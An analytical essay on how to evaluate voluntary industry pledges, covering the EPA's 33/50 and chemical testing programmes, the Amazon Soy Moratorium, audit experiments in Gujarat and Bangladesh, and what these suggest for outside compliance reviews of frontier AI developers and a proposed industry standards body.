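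The agency was also at fault. It set no firm deadlines, and it took almost three years to decide what else it needed to know about one of the flame retardants. It had reserved the right to require tests but never used it. It had not assessed the risk to children even for the six chemicals with enough data. The inspector general concluded that EPA had shown it could not meet its children's health goals through a voluntary programme. That is a fair conclusion about this pilot, but a voluntary programme with deadlines and a credible threat of regulation might have done better.

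### Four things to measure in a testing pledge

Coverage is the share of a company's relevant products that it tests as promised. The list of products must come from outside the pledge, or companies can improve their score by promising less. At the end of 2002, the chemical maker BASF had 35 commitments under the Challenge and none was more than a year overdue, which put it among the ten best companies in Denison and Florini's ranking. It had also reported making or importing 21 orphans, more than any other company, though it told EPA that three of these no longer belonged on the list. The choice of products also matters. The children's programme picked chemicals that already had plenty of data and left out phthalates, which were common in toys. For AI, measuring coverage would mean checking every major model a company releases, including those for which it publishes no model report.

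Judging whether sponsors were on time requires a fixed deadline and a public record of who has met it. EPA's 2004 report gives the end of 2004 as the deadline for new tests, but its timeline gives sponsors until the end of 2005 to submit all their data. Data sets still missing in July 2007 were two and a half years late by the first date and 18 months late by the second. The industry had promised an online tracking system but abandoned it, so Environmental Defense kept the only up-to-date public count, in a spreadsheet it built itself and updated 17 times in three years.

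New tests should be counted separately from old results and estimates, with a reason given for each test the company decided not to run, so that outsiders can judge the reasons. In 76 cases, sponsors argued that the combined evidence on a chemical made a test unnecessary, and EPA rejected 34 of those arguments. It also rejected 33 of 74 claims that a chemical needed less testing because it stayed inside closed equipment. Bishop and colleagues thought the agency was often too strict, and readers can follow the dispute because both sides' reasoning is public.

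Outside review is most useful before the tests, when a bad plan can still be changed, and again once the results are in. Reviewers also need the full studies. Companies that volunteered early had to submit only summaries, while those that waited for a legal requirement had to submit full reports. Denison pointed out in *No shame* that anyone who sees only a summary has to trust the company to have written it accurately and without bias. Reviewers may also lack the power to require changes to a testing plan. EPA recommended 154 additional animal tests to sponsors under the Challenge, and they declined to run 79 of them. Some of those refusals were probably sensible, but the companies whose products were under review made the decision.

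## Comparisons of signers with non-signers

A count of finished data sets shows whether chemical companies kept their commitment, but not how much testing they would have done if nobody had asked them to. For the calorie pledge, researchers estimated what the food companies would have done without it from those companies' earlier trend. More often, researchers compare signers with companies that could have signed but didn't.

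### Subtracting one change from another

Suppose a pledge asks companies to halve their emissions from a baseline year, and launches two years after that year. Signers emit 100 units in the baseline year, 80 at launch and 50 at the end. The signers have kept their promise and the sponsor announces a 50 percent cut, but emissions had already fallen by 20 of those 50 units before anyone signed.

Non-signers also emit 80 units at launch, and they end on 55. Something cut their emissions by 25 units without a pledge, perhaps new machinery or a recession. If the same thing would have happened to the signers, they too would have ended on 55. They ended on 50, so the estimated effect of the pledge is a cut of 5 units:

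effect = (50 − 80) − (55 − 80) = −30 − (−25) = −5

Economists call this difference-in-differences, because it subtracts the change among non-signers from the change among signers. A constant gap between the groups cancels out, so they don't need to start at the same level. If the groups differ a lot in size, researchers usually compare percentage changes instead of absolute ones, since a large polluter can cut more tonnes of pollution than a small one with the same effort.

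Attributing the 5 units to the pledge assumes that, without it, both groups' emissions would have changed by the same amount after launch (the parallel-trends assumption). Researchers can't test this directly because it concerns emissions that never happened, so they check whether the groups' emissions changed by similar amounts before launch. Suppose the non-signers had emitted 82 units in the baseline year. Their emissions would then have fallen by 2 units before launch, while the signers' fell by 20. Because the signers were already cutting much faster, their cutting 5 units more than the non-signers after launch would be no reason to credit the pledge.

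### Correcting for who signs

Self-selection often gives signers and non-signers different trends. For example, a manager who has already ordered a cleaner furnace may sign a promise to lower emissions. Economists have several ways to correct for this, but each relies on an assumption they can't prove from the data.

Matching pairs each signer with a non-signer that looked similar before the launch. Researchers typically estimate every company's probability of signing from traits such as its size and industry, then pair companies with similar probabilities. This helps avoid comparing a steelworks with a bakery, but it doesn't account for traits missing from the data, such as whether a company already had a furnace on order.

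Researchers use selection models to try to correct for those hidden traits. They again estimate how likely each company was to sign. If a company signed even though its visible traits made signing unlikely, it probably had some hidden reason, so the researchers add a term to the emissions calculation to allow for it. The correction works only if the researchers have correctly guessed how the hidden reasons for signing relate to the hidden reasons for cutting emissions.

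An instrument is something that changes whether companies sign but has no other influence on their emissions. Suppose a regulator draws lots to decide which companies to invite. Of the invited companies 40 percent sign, and of the others 10 percent do. The invited companies end up emitting an average of 3 units less. Because the lottery made the two groups alike, the invitations must have caused the difference. If they did so only by persuading an extra 30 percent of companies to sign, each extra signer must have cut 10 units:

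effect per signer = 3 / (0.40 − 0.10) = 10

But some companies that didn't sign might still cut their emissions because the letter worried them. The formula would count those cuts as the signers', so the estimate would be too large.

### The raw figures for 33/50

Economists have tried most of these methods on EPA's 33/50 programme of 1991 to 1995, which targeted 17 toxic chemicals. The programme suits the methods because federal law required factories to report their releases to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory, whether or not their owners signed. EPA (1999) published the totals for signers and non-signers in its final report on the programme.

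| Group | 1988 (million pounds) | 1990 | 1995 | Change 1988–90 | Change 1990–95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,294 signers | 935 | 743 | 338 | −20.5% | −54.6% |
| 8,873 non-signers | 562 | 522 | 335 | −7.1% | −35.8% |

These totals agree with Harrison's figure of 9 percentage points for what signers cut beyond the non-signers' pace.

Trends from before the launch make even this doubtful. From 1988 to 1990, signers' releases fell by 10.8 percent a year and non-signers' by 3.6 percent. From 1990 to 1995, the rates were 14.6 and 8.5 percent. The annual rate of decline therefore rose by 3.8 percentage points for signers and 4.9 for non-signers, and on that comparison the programme achieved nothing. Two years is a short period for judging a trend, and a fast pace may get harder to keep up as the cheap cuts run out. Still, signers were clearly already cutting releases faster than non-signers before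 EPA invited anyone to join.

The pledges were easy to keep because EPA credited any reduction since 1988, whatever its cause. According to a volume from the National Academies Press, a company would have received credit even if it had replaced one chemical with another only because technology had changed. Companies with measurable pledges promised to cut 370 million pounds from their 1988 releases, and by 1990 they had already cut 164 million.

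A treaty, the Montreal Protocol, also caused part of the fall. The list of 17 included two chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the United States banned their production from 1996 under the treaty. One of them, the solvent 1,1,1-trichloroethane, accounts for 27 percent of the total fall between 1990 and 1995.

### Seventeen years of studies

*EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999) studied firms in the US chemical industry. After correcting for differences between firms that chose to join and those that didn't, it found that participation led to a statistically significant fall in toxic releases from 1991 to 1993. Participation also lowered firms' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profitability. The lower return is some evidence that signers took new action, since a firm that only took credit for old cuts would have had few new expenses.

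Gamper-Rabindran (2006), in *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?*, left out the two ozone-depleting chemicals and weighted the others by toxicity. She compared plants' releases before and after the programme, and had to assume that a plant took part if its parent company had signed. Participation lowered releases in some industries, but not in most. Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?*, a summary of evaluations of several programmes, describes a study without the two chemicals, presumably hers, as finding that participation raised emissions.

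In *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, Vidovic and Khanna (2007) again studied whole firms, but in more industries than Khanna and Damon, from 1991 to 1995. (This is Neha Khanna. Madhu Khanna wrote the 1999 study and another discussed below.) The effect disappeared once they allowed for the cuts firms had made before the launch and for changes that affected all firms in a given year. This result agrees with the raw figures, in which signers were ahead of non-signers from the start.

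Innes and Sam (2008) also studied firms in a wide range of industries and controlled for industry and year, but found significant reductions during the programme and from 1996 to 1998. Firms that inspectors had visited before the programme were more likely to join and to cut their releases. Innes and Sam quote EPA's assurance that participation was "enforcement neutral", meaning that signers would get no relief from normal enforcement and non-signers would get no extra attention, but some firms may not have believed this.

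These researchers all treated a company's signature as if it covered the whole company. Bi and Khanna (2008), in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, obtained records of which plants had told EPA they were taking part. Only 1,033 of the roughly 5,800 plants owned by signing companies had done so. Across 12,463 plants, participants reduced releases about 35 percent a year faster than other plants (closer to 30 percent after converting the paper's logarithms to ordinary percentages). When Bi and Khanna counted every plant of a signing company as a participant, the figure dropped to about 6 percent.

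Those figures come from a preliminary draft. The published version, *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012), also concludes that participating plants cut faster and that data on whole firms make the effect look smaller. The draft also found an effect on the 15 chemicals that don't harm the ozone layer, so the treaty can't be the whole explanation. The effect came from plants that joined in 1991, and later joiners did not do significantly better than non-participants.

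Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, used the same plant records to test whether plants would cut their releases without a reward for volunteering. EPA gave its publicity and certificates to companies, so a plant gained nothing extra by volunteering. Among 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all signed, Vidovic and Khanna compared the 126 that had volunteered with the 1,908 that hadn't. Releases fell by 46.3 percent at the volunteers and 42.8 percent at the others. After correcting for selection and past releases, they concluded that participation was not associated with the decline.

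That conclusion is stronger than the estimates justify. In one of the three main models, participation significantly reduced releases. In another, the estimated reduction was 43 percent, with a margin of error running from a 75 percent reduction to a 29 percent increase. With only 126 participating plants, the study could easily have missed a large effect. Vidovic and Khanna also tried a larger sample of 8,583 plants, 792 of them participants, and again found no significant effect.

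### After the programme ended

A company that signed only for the publicity had no reason to keep its releases down after 1995, when EPA closed the programme. Hoang, McGuire and Prakash (2016), in *Is there Life after Death?*, followed about 20,000 plants until 2013. They weighted releases by toxicity and controlled for membership of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own programme. Simple difference-in-differences estimates put participants' releases 25 percent lower during the programme, 33 percent lower from 1996 to 2004 and 28 percent lower from 2005 to 2013.

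They checked for parallel trends by charting releases in the years before the launch, and the two groups appear to move together. EPA's totals, however, show signers' releases falling much faster in those years. The charts and the totals can both be right because the charts average the logarithms of plants' toxicity-weighted releases, which gives a very large plant far less influence than it has on a total in pounds.

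Hoang and colleagues also found that participants' releases of chemicals the programme did not cover were lower, by 10 percent during the programme, 26 percent in the years to 2004 and 58 percent after that. They think that plants learned to prevent pollution and applied the lessons elsewhere. Participants did adopt more techniques for preventing pollution at source, though this lead shrank over time. But it would be surprising if a pledge that ended in 1995 had its largest effect a decade or more later, on chemicals it did not cover. One would expect this pattern if participants' releases were following a different long-term trend for some other reason, such as their industry shrinking or their owners caring more about pollution.

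With an instrumental variable, the estimated effect on the 17 chemicals was much larger, at 66 percent during the programme and more than 90 percent afterwards. A third model, which allowed each year's releases to depend on the previous year's, produced a much smaller estimate, but its instruments failed a validity test.

| Study | Who counted as a participant | What the researchers measured | Effect of participation |
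|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and Damon | Chemical firms that signed | Toxic releases, 1991–93 | Reduction |
| Gamper-Rabindran | All plants of signing firms | Toxicity-weighted releases of 15 chemicals | No reduction in most industries |
| Vidovic and Khanna (2007) | Signing firms | Releases, 1991–95 | None after allowing for earlier cuts |
| Innes and Sam | Signing firms | Releases, 1992–98 | Reduction |
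| Bi and Khanna | Plants that volunteered | Releases, 1988–95 | Reduction |
| Vidovic and Khanna (2011) | Plants that volunteered | Releases by weight and by toxicity, 1991–95 | No clear effect |
| Hoang and colleagues | Plants that volunteered | Toxicity-weighted releases to 2013 | Reduction, of very uncertain size |

### Why similar data gave opposite answers

Part of the disagreement comes from treating a firm's signature as covering all its plants. If 18 percent of a signing company's plants volunteer and each cuts its releases by an extra 35 percent, and the rest make no extra cuts, the average extra cut across all its plants is about 6 percent. That is almost exactly the difference between Bi and Khanna's two estimates.

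Data on individual plants bring a new problem, though, because self-selection can also happen inside a company. A firm that had to offer EPA a few plants might well have picked those that were due for a refit. Vidovic and Khanna's 2011 study could instead understate the pledge's effect, because its non-participating plants all belonged to companies that had promised cuts and could make them at any plant. If a company told all its plants to reduce releases, the participating plants would look no better than the others, even if the pledge had worked well.

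The choice of instrument matters at least as much. Vidovic and Khanna used the cuts each plant made between 1988 and 1990 to help predict which plants would volunteer, assuming those cuts did not otherwise affect later releases. Bi and Khanna tested the same variable and rejected it because that assumption failed in their data. Their main instrument was whether EPA had invited the parent company in one of its first two rounds of letters. When Vidovic and Khanna applied Bi and Khanna's general approach to their own data, the estimated effect changed sign, and participants appeared to have increased their releases.

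Hoang and colleagues used only the first round, which went to about 600 companies. They argued that EPA had chosen these companies for their rank in *Fortune* magazine rather than their emissions. In its final report, however, EPA described them as the companies with the greatest releases and said its staff followed up with them more than with others. Large polluters under extra attention may cut their releases whether or not they sign, which could explain why the estimate rose above 90 percent.

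The result also depends on how pollution is measured. Between 1988 and 1995, releases of toluene, the largest of the 17 chemicals by weight, fell by 54 percent, while releases of cadmium and its compounds rose by 30 percent. Toluene releases were so much larger that the rise in cadmium made no visible difference to the total weight. If a plant replaces a large amount of a mild substance with a small amount of a very poisonous one, its releases can fall by weight but rise when weighted by toxicity.

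A factory can also cut its air emissions by moving the pollution into water, for example by washing solvent out of its exhaust and pouring the water down the drain. In a study that covered only air, this would look like a reduction in pollution. Gamper-Rabindran therefore examined air, water and land separately, and found that the programme's effect differed between them and between industries.

Reporting rules also make the results harder to interpret. In 1991 factories began to report the waste they sent away to be recycled or burned for energy, but EPA left these shipments out of the 33/50 totals. A plant could therefore improve its record by sending solvent to a recycler, even if it used as much as before. Factories could also revise their reports for any earlier year. In *Toxic Substances*, GAO found it difficult to tell whether the reductions in the database were valid and permanent.

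Researchers who tried to separate the programme's effects from those of regulation faced errors in the database. All 17 chemicals were subject to the Clean Air Act, but Bui and Kapon found that the database marked only two as such, so anyone who relied on its labels would have treated the other 15 as unregulated.

The evidence supports some effect on the plants that joined early, but not a reliable estimate of its size. In the raw totals, signers were already ahead of non-signers before the launch, which is a strong reason to distrust the larger estimates.

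### When a pledge changes non-signers too

Every comparison so far assumes that the pledge did not affect non-signers. If it also prompted them to cut their emissions, the comparisons understate the pledge's effect.

In September 2007, Ohio's environmental agency, embarrassed by the state's high rank in the national pollution figures, invited 100 of the state's largest emitters to join the Tox-Minus Initiative. Each participant would set its own five-year goal and report its progress every year. Of the invited plants, 44 joined, along with nine that had not been invited. Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, could therefore compare plants that joined, plants that declined and plants that were never invited.

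The researchers matched participants with similar non-participants and compared their emissions before and after the launch. They then used a triple difference, which adds a comparison between invited and uninvited plants. Invited plants significantly reduced their air emissions whether or not they joined.

Suppose invited plants that joined cut 20 units, invited plants that declined cut 15, and uninvited plants cut 5. Comparing joiners with decliners gives an effect of 5 units, while comparing joiners with uninvited plants gives 15. Comparing decliners with uninvited plants also shows that the decliners cut 10 units more.

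Plants may have taken the letter as a hint that Ohio would regulate if they did nothing. Griffiths and colleagues found nothing in the recruitment material to suggest this, but thought companies might have reasoned that way. Another possible explanation is that the agency invited plants with high emissions in 2005, and a plant tends to look cleaner after an unusually dirty year. The researchers reduced this problem in one version of the analysis by comparing 2012 with 2003. Large emitters can also cut more tonnes than small ones, and the recession that began soon after the launch may have hit them harder.

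Joining the pledge did seem to matter for some pollutants. Participants cut emissions regulated under the Clean Air Act by significantly more than non-participants did, so the pledge may have worked best where companies already faced legal pressure to cut emissions.

Every study of 33/50 could have the same problem, because EPA's invitation letters may have led non-signers to cut their releases too. EPA wrote to about 7,600 companies, and roughly 6,300 of the 8,900 non-signers had received an invitation. From 1990 to 1995, non-signers cut the 17 chemicals by 36 percent, while releases of other chemicals in the database, from signers and non-signers together, fell by only 25 percent. The treaty and the prospect of new air pollution rules probably explain part of this difference. If the letters also contributed, comparing signers with non-signers understates the effect, while using the letters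 as an instrument overstates it, because that method counts cuts the letters prompted at non-signers as effects of signing.

Knowledge can spread between companies as well. Bui and Kapon studied state programmes that offered factories technical advice, training or grants for preventing pollution. They relied on when each state adopted its programme, which individual factories did not choose, instead of comparing companies that took part with companies that didn't. Across nearly 6,500 plants over 16 years, the programmes reduced an average plant's annual releases by 11 to 15 percent. Plants in other states benefited too, mostly because they belonged to the same industry and less because they were nearby. Technical advice reduced releases only of substances that weren't already subject to conventional regulation, the reverse of the pattern in Ohio.

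### Pooling many programmes

Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides of George Mason University combined the results of many voluntary environmental programmes, covering more than 30,000 firms. According to EPOnline's *Study* (2008), a news report on their work, firms outside the programmes performed 7.7 percent better than participants. Where participants monitored themselves without outside certification, non-participants did 24 percent better.

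Pooling studies reduces random error but not bias from self-selection. If growing firms with rising emissions are more likely to join, as they were in the greenhouse gas registry, participants will look worse in study after study, and pooling the results will give a more precise estimate with the same bias. The 7.7 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that joining makes firms perform worse, but better evidence against the assumption that members of these programmes are cleaner than other firms. The gap between 24 and 7.7 percent is similarly weak evidence about the effect of requiring certification, because programmes that require it also differ from the others in their aims and in the firms they attract.

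An average also hides large differences between programmes. In the evaluations that Resources summarises, effects range from zero to 28 percent. The 33/50 programme had by far the largest effect, while programmes on energy and climate stayed below 10 percent. For Climate Wise, another EPA programme, any effect on participants had disappeared after two years. A pooled figure would therefore be a poor prediction for any one of these programmes, and even less reliable for a pledge about something other than pollution.

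### The Amazon Soy Moratorium

A pledge by grain traders in Brazil was easier to evaluate. In 2006, after a Greenpeace campaign, the main traders promised not to buy soy grown on recently deforested land in the Amazon. *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) used satellite data to estimate the pledge's effect.

Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell by 84 percent between 2004 and 2012, but the government tightened its own forest policies in the same period. A simple comparison of clearing before and after the traders' moratorium began in 2006 would therefore include the effect of those policies in the moratorium's estimated effect. Heilmayr and colleagues used a triple difference to separate the two. They compared land suitable for soy with unsuitable land, in the Amazon and in the neighbouring Cerrado savanna, which the moratorium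 did not cover, before and after the moratorium began.

Invented figures show how this works. Each is the percentage of the remaining natural vegetation that farmers clear in a year.

| Land | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, suitable for soy | 3.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Amazon, unsuitable | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Cerrado, suitable for soy | 3.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Cerrado, unsuitable | 2.0 | 1.8 | −0.2 |

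effect = [−2.0 − (−1.0)] − [−0.5 − (−0.2)] = −1.0 − (−0.3) = −0.7

Comparison with unsuitable land in the Amazon removes the effect of government policies that protected all Amazon forest. Comparison with the Cerrado removes changes that affected soy everywhere, such as a drop in its price. The remaining fall of 0.7 percentage points is specific to soy land in the Amazon. A government policy that affected only that land would still distort the result.

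The real estimate was similar, at 0.66 percentage points, plus or minus 0.32. Heilmayr and colleagues calculated that the moratorium prevented about 18,000 square kilometres of deforestation between 2006 and 2016, plus or minus 9,000. They stressed that this effect depended on public monitoring of deforestation and public registers of rural property. Traders elsewhere might therefore achieve less without such state support.

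Displacement could make the estimate too high. If a farmer who can't sell soy from newly cleared Amazon land clears 10 hectares of the Cerrado instead, the Amazon figure falls by 10 and the Cerrado figure rises by 10. The comparison then shows a gap of 20 hectares, although the total area cleared hasn't changed. Displacement within the Amazon is harder to detect. A farmer can plant soy on old pasture, and the rancher who sold that pasture can clear forest for cattle on land unsuitable for soy.

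Even so, this evidence is stronger than anything available for 33/50. Satellites record clearing whether or not anyone reports it, and had done so for years before the pledge. No comparable record exists of the tests that AI companies run in private. Self-selection was also less of a problem, because the traders made the promise but farmers did the clearing. Farmers were subject to the moratorium without having volunteered for it, and most had few other buyers.

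Despite the moratorium's success, Brazil's competition authority ordered the traders in August 2025 to suspend it during an investigation into whether the agreement was anticompetitive, and a legal battle over the order followed. In January 2026 the traders' association Abiove announced that its members were withdrawing, as the state of Mato Grosso began to deny tax breaks to companies whose environmental buying rules went beyond the law. Satellites are still collecting data, so researchers can now repeat the comparison to measure the effect of companies leaving the agreement.

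## Experiments on who does the checking

Few pledges can be checked by satellite, as the soy traders' was, so somebody usually has to visit the company, and somebody has to choose and pay that inspector. Two experiments changed how factories were checked and measured the result. In both, a lottery decided which factories got the new checks, which avoids the self-selection problem in the studies of 33/50.

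### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. The factory chooses and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment conducted with the regulator. It covered all 473 eligible plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions around the state's two largest cities.

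A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (some $800), yet plants reported paying an average of 24,000. This gap suggested that many auditors hadn't taken all the readings they submitted.

The lottery put 233 plants into a reformed system and left 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
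2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever they reported.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, accuracy affected pay. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants in the old system. Auditors had reported about 85 percent of readings at these plants as within the legal limit, but the colleges found only 56 percent within it. Duflo and colleagues treat the difference, 29 percent of readings, as false reports of compliance. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

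Under the reform, the gap shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported far more violations at the reformed plants, so the change wasn't due to honest auditors replacing dishonest ones.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at plants in the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The worst polluters made nearly all the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant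 exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent where the excess was under half.

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. The changes probably depend on one another. An auditor could take a higher fee and still skip the measurements if nobody checked, and the checks would matter less if auditors could still win customers with a reputation for leniency. Reported pollution at plants in the reformed system jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But every auditor in that system became eligible at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than the rest.

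### What carries over to a pledge

The Gujarat plants were subject to a legal limit, not a voluntary pledge. The result for auditors applies to pledges better than the result for pollution does. An auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to please the client, whether the client wants to satisfy a regulator or appear to have kept a pledge. But the dirtiest plants probably cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity, and a company that breaks a pledge usually faces no comparable penalty.

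In a typical year, about 30 percent of plants filed no audit despite the threat of closure, some because they said the rule didn't apply to them. The reform didn't significantly change this. A company that has only made a voluntary pledge has even less reason to let an auditor in.

The repeat visits worked because a college could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet a few days later. A second team could similarly rerun a capability test on the same version of an AI model, but to check how managers decided whether the result was acceptable, it would have to rely on meeting minutes and people's memories.

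Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries. They also write that in every market they know of, the audited company hires its own auditor, so AI companies that hire their own reviewers would be following normal practice.

### Safety committees in Bangladesh

In 2013 the Rana Plaza garment factory in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,134 people. The government then required factories with at least 50 workers to set up safety committees of workers and managers, but did little to enforce this. A group of 29 clothing brands and retailers, including Gap, Target and Walmart, promised to enforce the rule on their suppliers through a joint body, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. The buyers made this pledge, but the factories had to do most of the work.

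Boudreau, in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, studied 84 of these factories, which employed nearly 92,000 people. The Alliance first ran its programme in 41 factories chosen by lottery, and the other 43 waited until the study was over. Four committee members from each factory got two days of training. Each committee then wrote a plan of the activities the law required, and for six months the Alliance monitored its progress by email, phone and site visits. A factory that repeatedly failed to send evidence risked suspension by all 29 buyers. The threat was credible, because the Alliance suspended 179 factories during its five and a half years.

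Boudreau's team visited every factory before the programme and again about five months later, by which time four factories had dropped out.

| What the team measured | Programme factories compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Compliance with the committee law (index) | 0.22 standard deviations higher |
| Committees that had carried out a risk assessment | 56 percent, against 15 percent |
| Safety conditions and awareness (index) | About 0.15 standard deviations higher |
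| Workers visiting the factory clinic each day | About 15 percent fewer, in the 62 factories with usable records |
| Job satisfaction and well-being (index) | 0.14 standard deviations lower |
| Progress on building repairs | No clear difference |
| Workers' knowledge of safety | No clear difference |
| Officially recorded injuries | No clear difference |
| Wages and employment | No clear difference |
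| Output per hour worked | Somewhat higher, but not reliably so |

The injury records are hard to interpret because a good committee encourages workers to report injuries they would once have ignored, which can hide a real improvement in safety. Capability testing has a similar problem, since a developer that tests thoroughly will tend to find a greater number of dangerous capabilities than one that barely tests.

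Four or five months later, after the intensive monitoring had ended, the programme factories still complied better with the law. Their lead on safety was no longer statistically significant, and the fall in job satisfaction had disappeared. In the first months, the gains came mostly from well-managed factories. Badly managed ones did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied, so stricter checking may achieve little where a company cannot respond to it.

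The buyers' own records made the programme look better than it was. Of 36 factories that had started the programme before the five-month visit, Boudreau's team found 13 where the committee had not done a risk assessment, though the Alliance's records listed one as done at all 13. In a couple of cases the factory had falsified the document, and in a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee. The factories had emailed the Alliance much of its evidence, and the team found the errors by visiting and asking.

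The Alliance worked for the buyers in both groups, so the experiment shows what closer checking can add but not who should do it. The Alliance also helped fund the research, though no funder had the right to review or block the paper before its release. The nearest equivalent in AI would be large customers who jointly refuse to buy from a developer that fails a check.

### Outside reviews of AI safety frameworks

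*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) explains how an outside reviewer could check whether an AI developer follows its own safety framework. The reviewer would not judge whether the framework is good.

They describe three versions, from the least demanding to the most.

| | Minimal | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
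| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm and a firm that tests AI models | A Big Four firm and specialists |
| Access | Public documents, organisation charts and similar material | Also internal reports and interviews with staff | Also evidence of daily practice, monitoring systems and code |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
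| If the company fails | No delay to its plans | It delays certain steps until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain steps until it complies in key areas |

The minimal version would catch very little, because a reviewer who saw only policies and organisation charts could confirm that a company has a testing team but not that the team tested a particular model. The Alliance had more evidence than that and still recorded the committees as having done risk assessments they had never done.

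No type of firm is an obvious choice. The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have long experience with compliance work and confidential information, but they know little about advanced AI and may find the market too small to be worth entering. Firms such as METR and Apollo Research know how to test the models, but they are small and have never done a compliance review. Pairing the two kinds of firm would fill these gaps, but it would cost more and could make it unclear who is responsible for a mistake.

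Secrecy is a serious objection to outside review, because a reviewer may learn how a company protects its model weights. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest logging every file the reviewer opens and keeping sensitive papers in a supervised room. They also note that banks and cloud providers, which have a lot to protect, routinely let private firms review their security.

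The cost of a review includes staff time and lawyers as well as the reviewer's fees. Some of that cost is the same for companies of any size, so reviews would burden small developers most. Homewood and colleagues recommend that companies check themselves first, so that the reviewer spends less time on problems the company could have found alone.

Vague promises may be harder to deal with than secrecy or cost. In its original framework, for example, OpenAI called its own risk thresholds "speculative". Employees may also hide problems because they fear retaliation or would gain from a launch. But some may tell a reviewer things they have never told their managers.

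By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had both promised to commission such reviews. Either company could keep this promise without publishing anything, and a bare announcement that a review took place would be weak evidence. A useful announcement would include the reviewer's name, the version of the framework, the period covered and where the company fell short.

In all three versions, the company would choose and pay its reviewer, as the plants did in Gujarat's old system. Homewood and colleagues recognise that reviewers might go easy on a client they want to keep, so they propose choosing a reviewer that sells the company no other services, such as consulting or model testing. This is in tension with their suggestion of hiring a model-testing firm, since they count such firms' existing relationships with AI companies as an advantage. They also argue that auditors have reputations to protect. Duflo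 and colleagues are less confident in this safeguard, because recent American history suggests that reputation alone doesn't keep reports honest, even in markets with only a few large auditors.

AI companies could copy the Gujarat reform by paying into a common fund and letting an outside body assign reviewers at random. But so few firms are qualified that the body might have little choice of whom to assign. A reviewer would also need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs this kind of time to learn about a company.

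### An industry testing body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led body to set standards for testing AI models. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

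Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the group by early 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they had originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration. The plan therefore leaves out an important part of its model, FINRA, which works under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

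The body would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Certification alone is not very reassuring. Gujarat's regulator also certified its auditors, made audit teams requalify every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could strike off anyone who cheated. Even so, 29 percent of readings were false.

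Whether a developer could pick its own auditor from the certified list matters more. If the body assigned auditors and paid them from membership fees, no developer could choose a lenient one. But the members would still fund the body together, and they might all prefer easy standards. Government testers avoid this particular conflict because developers don't pay them.

A voluntary body can also check only the companies that join. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

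*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes some alternatives. Elon Musk wants the leading American and Chinese companies to test one another's models before release. Rivals would have little reason to be lenient unless they traded favours, but companies would worry more about secrecy with them than with most other reviewers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants outside teams to have "employee-like access" to developers. That would help reviewers see more than what a company sends them, but it wouldn't make them independent if the company could replace them.

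The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that OpenAI supports, would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators. Developers could then no longer opt out of review, but they might still ignore the findings, as sponsors in the chemical programme could ignore EPA's recommendations. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that companies must also be required to fix the problems evaluators find. The Gujarat results support her view, since honest audits reduced pollution mainly at the plants the regulator was most likely to punish.

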